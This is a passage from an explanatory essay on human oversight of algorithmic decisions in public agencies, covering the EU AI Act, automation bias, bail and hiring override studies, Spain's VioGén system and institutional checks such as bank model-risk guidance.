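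The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed Articles 14 and 26, which had been due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as scoring benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to those classed as high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. According to the law's preamble, the delay was needed because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. Until December 2027, the softened Article 4 is the only one of these three duties in force.

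Some agencies will have longer to comply. A high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An agency that introduced a scoring system in 2026 and made no significant design changes could therefore use it for about four years before Articles 14 and 26 applied.

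The act also has permanent gaps. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European navy in the position of the American forces that nearly boarded the Chinese ship might have had no duties under it. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise another exception, which lets a provider decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. A provider can do so if, for example, the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But an official may still defer to a system that only "supports" a decision, and a provider that uses this exception escapes the duty to address automation bias.

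The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how much the score determined the decision on a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even if a person has full formal power to depart from the score. An agency that trains its staff and lets them override the model might therefore still be making automated decisions if they almost never do so.

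### Rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train operators to interpret and act on the output, and must provide suitable human oversight and accountability. Where appropriate, they must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum mainly instructs agencies on managing their systems, and it gives much less detail than Article 14 about what the overseer must be able to do.

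In a foreword to Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, the Labour MP Allison Gardner writes that the United Kingdom "currently lacks an overarching legal structure for AI". The country's most relevant statute is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. According to guidance that the UK's data protection regulator issued before the act, human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer takes an active part, has the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and considers all the available data and any other relevant factors.

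A decision that fails the British test can still be lawful. For most kinds of personal data, the act allows an organisation to take significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement, provided that it tells the person affected and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. An official with power to change the result may therefore become involved only after someone complains. Public bodies must still obey the rule against fettering their discretion, so an authority could comply with the data act and still act unlawfully.

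Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments assign each system one of four impact levels. Systems at the two lower levels can decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Training requirements also increase with the level. At the highest level, staff must take recurring courses, and the department must be able to verify that they did.

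Canada has the clearest rule about when a person must decide, while Article 14 is the most specific about what that person must be able to understand and do. None of these rules, as written, sets a minimum number of wrong outputs an overseer must catch or a maximum number of correct ones they may reject.

### Whether awareness is enough

That omission is behind the main objection to Article 14. The article requires providers to help people remain aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier question whether awareness will reduce it. The bias has many causes, including tiredness, workload, task difficulty, screen design and whether anyone holds the user accountable. Knowing about the bias does not give an overworked official more time. The article places the awareness duty only on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, even though the deployer controls the workload.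 A provider could be tempted to add a warning about over-reliance to the manual and consider the duty done.

Zerilli and colleagues write that decades of research show automation bias and related problems affect experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. But they also cite early evidence from simulated trials in which warning judges about the relatively low accuracy of a criminal risk tool seemed to reduce some of the bias. Such a warning is more useful than a general reminder that people trust computers too much, because it tells the judge something specific about the tool.

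Awareness is also hard to enforce. A court would usually need to see many decisions to establish that an official was biased, since a single wrong one might be an honest mistake. Sometimes it is unclear which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the provider's fairness threshold of 80 per cent. An employer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not have to adopt the provider's threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mostly on expert witnesses, who could examine, for example, how quickly officials approved each output.

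Warnings can also lead officials to reject too many right outputs. If the law penalises only over-reliance, providers have a reason to make officials doubt everything, which harms the deployer and the people concerned when right outputs are rejected. Suppose an agency gives its officials 100 wrong outputs and 100 right ones (again, these figures are invented). After a warning, the number of wrong outputs they follow falls from 40 to 30, but the number of right outputs they reject rises from 10 to 25. The officials are now more aware of automation bias, but they make 55 mistakes instead of 50.

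Laux and Ruschemeier answer their own objection by noting that Article 14 requires oversight to be *effective*, which they read as an obligation to use measures that work. They also think it plausible that Article 26 extends the awareness duty to deployers, for the causes of automation bias that deployers control. The details could go into the harmonised standards, the technical documents that explain how to comply with the act. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require such expensive testing for every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.

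The reply is convincing as a reading of the law, since oversight that fails to catch errors is hard to call effective. Its practical value depends on what the standards eventually require. A checklist could confirm that officials have training, time and formal authority, but only testing them on outputs already known to be right or wrong would show whether they use that authority well.

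## The view that officials should usually follow the model

Economists have measured how well officials overrule models, mainly in courts and hiring offices. In the studies of bail and hiring, officials who overruled the model usually made worse decisions. People who hold this view conclude that officials should normally follow a model that has proved more accurate than they are, even when they disagree with it.

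Supporters of this view accept that the model will sometimes be wrong. An official who always follows a model that is right 80 per cent of the time will make a mistake in one case out of five. They claim that the official would make even more mistakes by choosing when to follow it.

### Meehl's broken leg

The argument goes back to a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, which compared two ways of predicting what people will do. Grove and Meehl later described them as a formal method, which uses an equation, graph or actuarial table to calculate a probability, and an informal one, in which a person forms an impression "in the head". A parole board uses the formal method when it adds up points for age and past convictions, and the informal one when it interviews the prisoner and forms a view.

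Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, call the main finding the "Golden Rule". When statistical rules and human experts use the same evidence to predict social outcomes, the rules are at least as reliable as the experts and usually more so. This also seems to be true of some other subjects. One formula predicts the auction price of mature red Bordeaux better than expert tasters do, and accounts for 83 per cent of the variation in price.

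The condition that both use the same evidence allows for an exception when a person has information that the formula lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, because a broken leg almost always keeps people at home, is easy to confirm, and is too rare for the formula's designers to have included it.

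Now suppose a colleague says the professor looked tired at lunch. The formula doesn't include this either, but it is a poor reason to depart from the formula. Professors are often tired, so the 90 per cent figure must have been based on plenty of tired people, most of whom went to the cinema anyway. Meehl worried that people would treat facts like this as if they were broken legs.

### Why people find too many exceptions

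On a yes-or-no question, an override corrects a mistake if the model was wrong and creates one if the model was right. Overriding therefore reduces the number of mistakes only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the official overrides.

Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and an official overrides it in 180. If the official picked those cases at random, the model would be wrong in about 36 of them. The official would correct 36 mistakes and create 144, so the total would rise from 200 to 308. To break even, the official has to find a group of cases in which the model's errors are two and a half times as common as usual. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, they have to be ten times as common. (These figures treat every mistake as equally harmful.)

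Officials rarely get the feedback they would need to learn this skill. A judge will certainly hear about it if a released defendant kills someone, but never finds out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well if released.

Fear of blame can also lead officials to override a model for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied Kentucky bail judges, who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. This is consistent with the recommendation reducing the blame judges risked by being lenient, since a judge who can point to it presumably has some protection if the defendant reoffends.

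### Bail judges

The most detailed test of overrides comes from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It awarded points for factors such as age at first arrest, previous convictions and pending charges, and recommended detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score, which was about 16 per cent of cases.

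The judges could override the algorithm for any reason, and did so in 18 per cent of cases. They released 54 per cent of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

A judge may depart from the algorithm because she thinks the city should release more people, which does not show that she predicts badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 per cent of defendants, they compared the rate of misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) in that group with what the rate would have been if the city had released the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores. If the judge's group had the higher rate, she had predicted less well than the algorithm.

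Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers could not observe whether they would have missed a court date if released. They estimated this by comparing judges. Defendants arrested at the same time and place went to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100 per cent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent for all defendants. They repeated the exercise for defendants below each of a series of risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at different release rates.

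Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the version they published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 keeps that figure. On average, judges raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Misconduct among the people they released was 15.9 per cent, higher than the estimate for all defendants, so the judges seem to have detained many of the wrong people.

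The 90 per cent is a share of judges, not of overrides. It also depends on estimates of how people held in jail would have behaved if released. Without any assumptions about that behaviour, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. A more cautious version, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, still gave at least 87 per cent. The comparison with random choice is less certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent.

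Some of the judges' errors look like those of Meehl's tired professor. The less successful judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. Unrelated cases also affected judges' decisions. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, that judge's release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. This drop occurred among the less successful judges, with no detectable change among the more successful ones.

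### Hiring managers

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The test was useful, since workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25 per cent longer. This was valuable because half of the workers left within about three months, often after weeks of paid training.

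The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool went unhired. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with 6 to 7 per cent shorter employment, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

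Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But managers sometimes passed over a higher-rated applicant and hired that person in a later month, so Hoffman and colleagues compared these workers with the lower-rated ones hired first. Greens stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when managers had hired reds first. The greens they had passed over stayed about 14 per cent longer than those reds, and the yellows about 12 per cent longer.

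The managers might have been choosing people who would work faster but leave sooner. For about a quarter of hires, the researchers had figures for output per hour, and these showed no sizeable benefit from exceptions. The lack of data on job offers is a bigger problem, because a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The evidence is therefore weaker than in the bail study, where cases reached judges almost at random.

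### Sentencing and other goals

The results from Virginia are harder to interpret. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) evaluated the state's adoption of risk scores in sentencing and found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges did use the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores, although they seemed to use the scores less over time.

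Stevenson and Doleac estimated the effects of introducing the scores and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations strictly. Such simulations have to assume how defendants would have behaved after different sentences, because that behavior cannot be observed.

Someone who favours following the model could see Virginia as a case of judges wasting useful information. Stevenson and Doleac suggest instead that the judges were pursuing other objectives, because they departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. For example, a judge may accept that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old, but give him a shorter sentence because she considers him less to blame. A high reoffending rate among the young people she treated leniently would not show that she had made a mistake.

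This objection is much weaker in the bail study, because the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges cared more about some types of misconduct than others. When the researchers weighted each type by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

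Where the law does allow several goals, defenders of the model can ask officials to keep those goals separate from the prediction. The judge in the example can record that she accepts the risk score and is reducing the sentence because of the defendant's age. Others can then consider whether that reason is lawful and whether she applies it consistently. If she claims instead that the score is wrong, her claim should be tested in the same way as any other prediction.

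### Experiments with people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 370 results from 106 laboratory experiments, seemed to support following the model. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most predate current LLMs.

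According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI were most likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI on its own. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) explains that when the AI was better, giving people the final say made the results worse. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on its own. A person can improve on that only by recognising which of its answers are wrong, and someone who is worse at the task will often find this difficult.

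The better of the two alone is a demanding standard, because a combination can beat people working without AI and still fall short of it. Recent medical trials show this pattern. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise several of them:

- In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well when researchers tested it alone.
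- In a 2025 trial, also by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. They did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.
- In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the trial did not show that they beat the AI alone.

Reviews published in 2026 also found that doctors with an LLM did better on average than doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis, though results varied and many studies had a serious risk of bias. The older pattern therefore holds only in part. Researchers have yet to show that adding a doctor improves on the LLM alone, but that does not show that doctors make the LLM's answers worse.

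Trials like these usually rely on written cases, which give the doctor and the chatbot the same facts. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, ask another question or notice that the notes belong to someone else. The trials therefore leave out most of the situations in which Meehl would have allowed an override. They may also overstate the chatbot's ability, because someone has already gathered the relevant information. Bokov and colleagues cite a study by Hager and colleagues that used 2,400 real cases to test LLMs on tasks such as gathering information and interpreting laboratory results. Good diagnostic accuracy did not guarantee that a model could manage the whole process.

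### When the official may know better

About 10 per cent of the bail judges did better than the algorithm, which is the best evidence against telling every official to follow the model. These judges overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. Their advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64, so luck does not explain the difference.

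A defender of the model can reply that an agency has no easy way to find these people. Years of experience, gender, political affiliation and legal training did not predict which judges would do well. Police work was the only background that did, and former police officers were less likely to do well. An agency could give officials more discretion once they had a good record, but building one would take a long time. The judges in the study had handled about 600 cases each on average, and the estimates for most individual judges were still too imprecise to rely on. Angelova and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to teach judges which additional facts deserve attention.

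The bail judges also had little chance to learn anything that was not in the file. They generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, who then appeared by video for less than five minutes. A social worker who has visited a family for a year knows far more than those judges did. Research on other professionals is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most of doctors' departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. They cite another in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more. According to Hoffman and colleagues, reviewers of scientific proposals add useful information that is not in applicants' CVs.

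Another limitation is that bail and hiring scores are predictions about the future, and nothing a judge can see in court directly contradicts a prediction. Many of the conflicts officials face are about the present, such as what a ship is carrying or whether a claimant lives alone. The benefits register example showed that the model's average accuracy is a poor guide in these cases. Defenders can accept this without giving up their view, because a reliable observation of the fact in question is as good a reason to depart from the model as a broken leg. They also need evidence that the model outperforms officials at the task, which an agency will rarely have for a chatbot's answer to an unusual question.

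Models also perform worst when conditions change. The city in the bail study had updated its tool several times to reflect its current defendants, and the study's data end in March 2020, when the city temporarily stopped using the tool because of the pandemic. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes a well-maintained algorithm in fairly stable years. After a sudden change in benefit rules or the local economy, an official might be right to distrust a score that had worked well the month before.

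Defenders reply that officials also learned their job under the old conditions, so their instincts may be just as out of date. They add that if a change affects everyone, it makes more sense to suspend or update the model than to have each official guess how far to adjust its recommendations. This is a good reply once managers know about the change, but officials who deal with claimants may notice it weeks earlier, so a rule about following the model needs to leave them a way to act on what they find.

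### A workable broken-leg rule

An agency could tell officials to follow a well-tested model unless they can answer three questions in writing:

1. What fact about this case would make the model's answer wrong?
2. How has someone verified it, other than by relying on the model's output?
3. Why could the model not have known it or taken it into account?

The first answer should name a fact strong enough to change the decision in most similar cases. Here is how the rule might apply to an invented bail model that has recommended detention, partly because the defendant missed two court dates:

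| Official's reason | Verified? | Could the model have known? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant was in hospital on both dates. | Yes, the hospital confirms it. | No, it counts missed dates but has no information about the reasons. | Override, if the missed dates were decisive. |
| One of the convictions belongs to someone with the same name. | Yes, from court records. | No, someone had entered the wrong data. | Correct the data and calculate the score again. |
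| The defendant is young and has several past convictions. | Yes, it is in the file. | Yes, the score already includes both facts. | Follow the model. |
| The defendant seemed evasive. | No. | No. | Follow the model unless someone finds better evidence. |
| Another defendant committed a murder while on release last week. | Yes. | No, but it says nothing about this defendant. | Follow the model. |

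In the second row, the official can correct the data instead of overriding the model. The model may well produce a different answer with the correct data, and the official doesn't have to guess how much the false conviction mattered.

The third question is harder to answer about an LLM, which has no fixed list of inputs, but the official can check whether the fact was in the documents the LLM received. If the fact was missing, it may be a broken leg. If it was there and the answer contradicts it, the LLM has made an error, and the official should not defer to the answer just because the LLM had the fact.

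The rule will prevent some good overrides, because a skilled official may sense that something is wrong before being able to prove it, and the rule requires evidence first. In an emergency there may be no time to find evidence, and the choice then depends on whether wrongly following the model or wrongly overriding it would cause more harm.

An agency should also track how often officials use the exception. If they override more than half of a model's recommendations of one kind, as the bail judges did with detention, either they are making exceptions too readily or the model is unsuitable for those cases. If the same verified fact keeps turning up, such as a recent separation among benefit claimants, it is too common to treat as an exception, and the developers should test whether adding it to the model improves its predictions.

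## The view that checking belongs to institutions, not to individual officials

The broken-leg rule works only with a model that someone has tested, and an official with a full caseload cannot do that testing. Someone has to compare thousands of outputs with what happened, and notice when officials override them too often or not at all. People who hold the third view think this work is the main protection against wrong outputs. They want the agency to show that a system works before anyone relies on it, keep auditing it afterwards, and answer for its failures.

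Defenders of this view can use much of the evidence for the other two. Officials sometimes follow wrong outputs, so their power to overrule the model may not protect anyone. They also reject correct outputs, as the bail judges did, but ordering them to follow the model would not help the people a poor model assesses wrongly.

### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all depend on abilities that people mostly lack.

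An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Giving officials real discretion does not solve the problem either. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges depart from risk scores more readily, but Green cites evidence from several places that they often do so to detain people the tool would have released. Policies that call for "meaningful" involvement usually mean that officials can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Officials in courts and similar settings can generally disagree already, and Green cites experiments in which explaining an algorithm's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong.

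He thinks the difficulty has a more basic cause than poor training. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to recognise its mistakes. That can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

Some of the evidence Green cites doesn't support him. In an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the tool's errors. So human oversight seems unreliable rather than useless.

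Green also objects that requiring human oversight makes poor systems look acceptable. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of rearrest, provided they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if the score cannot change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court needed to know whether it was good enough. Green thinks the court relied on the judge's discretion to avoid that question.

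Blame can then fall on the staff. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system. The detective could still have investigated properly, and Green accepts that front-line staff should not be completely immune.

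### Approval before use

Under Green's alternative, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in a written report. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the system was, and he suggests police facial recognition as one. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

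| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides. | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit. |
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit. | People decide without it. |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would have to test whether people make better decisions with the algorithm, as well as testing the algorithm alone. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then repeating them with the officials who would use the system. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring overrides after adoption.

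The public, or a body accountable to it, would then have to approve the report. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency. Its supporters need to show only that nobody should assume officials are good overseers, not that officials are poor ones.

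### VioGén in Spain

Spain's VioGén system shows that a formal power to change a score may have little effect on decisions. Police have used the system since 2007 to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, describes how Lobna Hemid reported her husband in January 2022. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions about him, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours had heard her screams on the night of the earlier attack but told the newspaper that the police had not interviewed them.

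Spanish officials told the Times that police accept the scores about 95 per cent of the time. *Integral Monitoring System in Cases of Gender Violence*, a 2018 paper by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and colleagues, gave the same figure and cited a 2014 thesis for it, so the officials may have been repeating an old number. According to the paper, officers could raise the risk level but never lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high had to accept it.

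A 95 per cent acceptance rate does not prove that officers deferred to the system, because they filled in the questionnaire themselves and the score already reflected much of what they believed. But the initial questionnaire was not accurate enough to justify much deference. If one woman's abuser attacks again and another's does not, the initial questionnaire scores the first woman higher about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The follow-up questionnaire does so slightly over 80 per cent of the time.

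The Times also found that 55 of 98 women who were later killed had ratings of negligible or low risk. Most women had such ratings (91 per cent of active cases in July 2018), so this figure is not an error rate. The other 9 per cent of cases may have accounted for 44 per cent of the deaths, which would mean the scores contained useful information. This comparison probably makes VioGén look more accurate than it was, because risk ratings tend to fall as a case goes on. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

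Judges were supposed to provide a separate check, but they could also see the scores. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly.

The government has since replaced the system with VioGén 2, which came into use in October 2024. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) reported that the officials in charge had decided in 2023 that the old platform could not take any more changes. The ministry also quoted an official as saying that the new version had more risk indicators, better calibration and links to more databases. The new police protocol was signed in January 2025 and took effect that July. According to CCOO, a Spanish trade union, it removed the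 lowest risk level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme.

It is too early to know whether the replacement works better. Madrid's regional government has counted four women allegedly killed by partners or former partners since October 2025, three of whom had low ratings, and has asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires. Four cases are too few to judge the replacement by, especially as "low" is now the bottom level. Spain's Interior Ministry has set up a committee to examine the circumstances of each killing, which may find patterns that no single police station could see.

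### Effective challenge in American banks

Bank supervisors in the United States have worked on a similar problem for longer. A bank may use a model to decide who can borrow or how much money to hold against losses, and a mistake in the model can affect thousands of loans. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to subject their models to *effective challenge*. This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. These people needed incentives to find fault, which are stronger if they did not build the model. They also needed the competence to understand it and the influence to make others act.

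In April 2026 the same two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance, along with several related documents listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps effective challenge and applies it from a model's development to its monitoring in use. Challengers need expertise, independence, and the "standing and influence" to bring about changes.

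Banks should generally validate a model before using it, which includes checking its assumptions and data and comparing its outputs with real results. If they need the model too urgently to wait, they should consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. They should also assess their models together, because several that share data or assumptions can fail at once. Banks should validate the models they buy too, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

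The new guidance is limited in force and scope. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes AI agents and generative AI, including chatbots, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about such systems. For now, the principle of effective challenge applies to a bank's credit score but not to its chatbot, for which the bank should still decide on suitable controls.

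### British analysis and American intelligence

In October 2012 the UK's Department for Transport cancelled the award of the West Coast rail franchise after finding mistakes in how officials had allowed for inflation and passenger numbers when calculating the financial guarantees required from bidders. Beeley notes in *Guidance on producing quality analysis for government* that this failure led to the work behind the Aqua Book, the government's guide to checking its own analysis. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed departments' models, and the first edition of the guide followed in 2015.

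The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), divides the work among four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. One person can sometimes fill several roles, but the assurer must never be the analyst. The assurer considers whether the analysis is correct and whether it suits its purpose. An error-free forecast of rail passenger numbers would pass the first test but fail the second if the department needed to know how much money a bidder could lose.

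The amount of checking depends on the complexity of the analysis and the harm an error could do. Analysts who lack time to check properly should disclose this in a statement accompanying the work. Unlike the American bank guidance, the Aqua Book covers generative AI, and recommends comparing the output with answers known to be correct.

American intelligence agencies have standards that focus more on the finished document. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain their judgements are, separate information from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. It also defines some words, such as "likely", which means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent.

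Both sets of rules could have helped with the report about the Chinese ship. An independent assurer might have compared the chatbot's account with the manifest reporting. With a clear description of sources, readers would have known that a chatbot had combined them, and considering alternatives would have meant asking what else the ship might be carrying. Nobody has disclosed whether the report had to meet the directive's standards or whether anyone checked it against them.

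Standards for documents are particularly useful for chatbots, whose errors are harder than a risk score's to predict from tests on past cases.

### What an agency can do that an official cannot

An agency can test a system on local cases before using it. In the benefits example, the model had to be right 99.9 per cent of the time before an official should follow it against a good register without further checks. If the agency tests the model on 100 claimants and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. To be reasonably confident of 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would need to test about 3,000 claimants and find no errors. No official could do this during an interview. The test might also show that the model is not accurate enough.

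An institution can also count errors across cases. The model described earlier is right 99 per cent of the time for most claimants but only 59 per cent of the time for one-tenth of them, perhaps those who recently separated. An official who sees 50 claimants a month will meet about five from the smaller group, and the model will be wrong about two of them. The official could easily mistake those errors for bad luck. Among 10,000 claimants, the model will be wrong about 410 people in the smaller group and only 90 in the larger one, a difference the institution is unlikely to miss.

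To get these figures, the agency has to find out the truth about a random sample of claimants, including some where the model and the register agree. If it examined only disputed cases, it would miss the errors that both sources share.

Once the agency knows where the errors are, it can limit the model's use. It could keep the model for most claimants and send a visitor to anyone who has recently separated. This would prevent far more errors than relying on each official to spot the problem, and it would avoid needless overrides among the other claimants.

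The agency can also commission an independent review. After the UK's Department for Education made a mistake in its 2024-25 school funding allocations, it investigated internally and then published an outside review. The department's own checks had missed the mistake, eight years after the first Aqua Book, so having a checking process does not guarantee that it works. But an official who found one wrong allocation could not have ordered an inquiry into the entire formula.

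Finally, an agency can withdraw a system altogether, which is the obvious remedy for a faulty formula like Robodebt's.

### Where institutional checking falls short

Validation relies on past cases, so it can miss a change in conditions. Suppose an agency decides 2,000 claims a month and audits its model every three months. If new benefit rules reduce the model's accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent just after an audit, officials who follow the model will make 600 more errors before the next one. More frequent monitoring would reduce that number, but some outcomes take months to appear. A supplier may also update a chatbot after the agency has tested it, so the test results may no longer apply.

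Reviewers may lack independence too. López Ossorio helped create VioGén, worked for the ministry that runs it, and led the study of predictive accuracy that the 2018 paper cites. The Aqua Book would require someone else to check the study's figures, though his involvement does not make them wrong. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* describes several offers since 2018 to audit the system confidentially and free of charge. According to the Times, the government refused to make the algorithm available for outside audit. After three women, one of them with a low rating, were killed within 24 hours in 2024, the interior minister said he still had "absolute confidence" in the system.

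Institutions can ignore even good reviewers, so the bank guidance calls for reviewers to have influence as well as expertise. Green proposes public approval as a solution, but a city council may know little about algorithms or want the system for political reasons. He acknowledges that nobody has fully worked out how to involve the public well.

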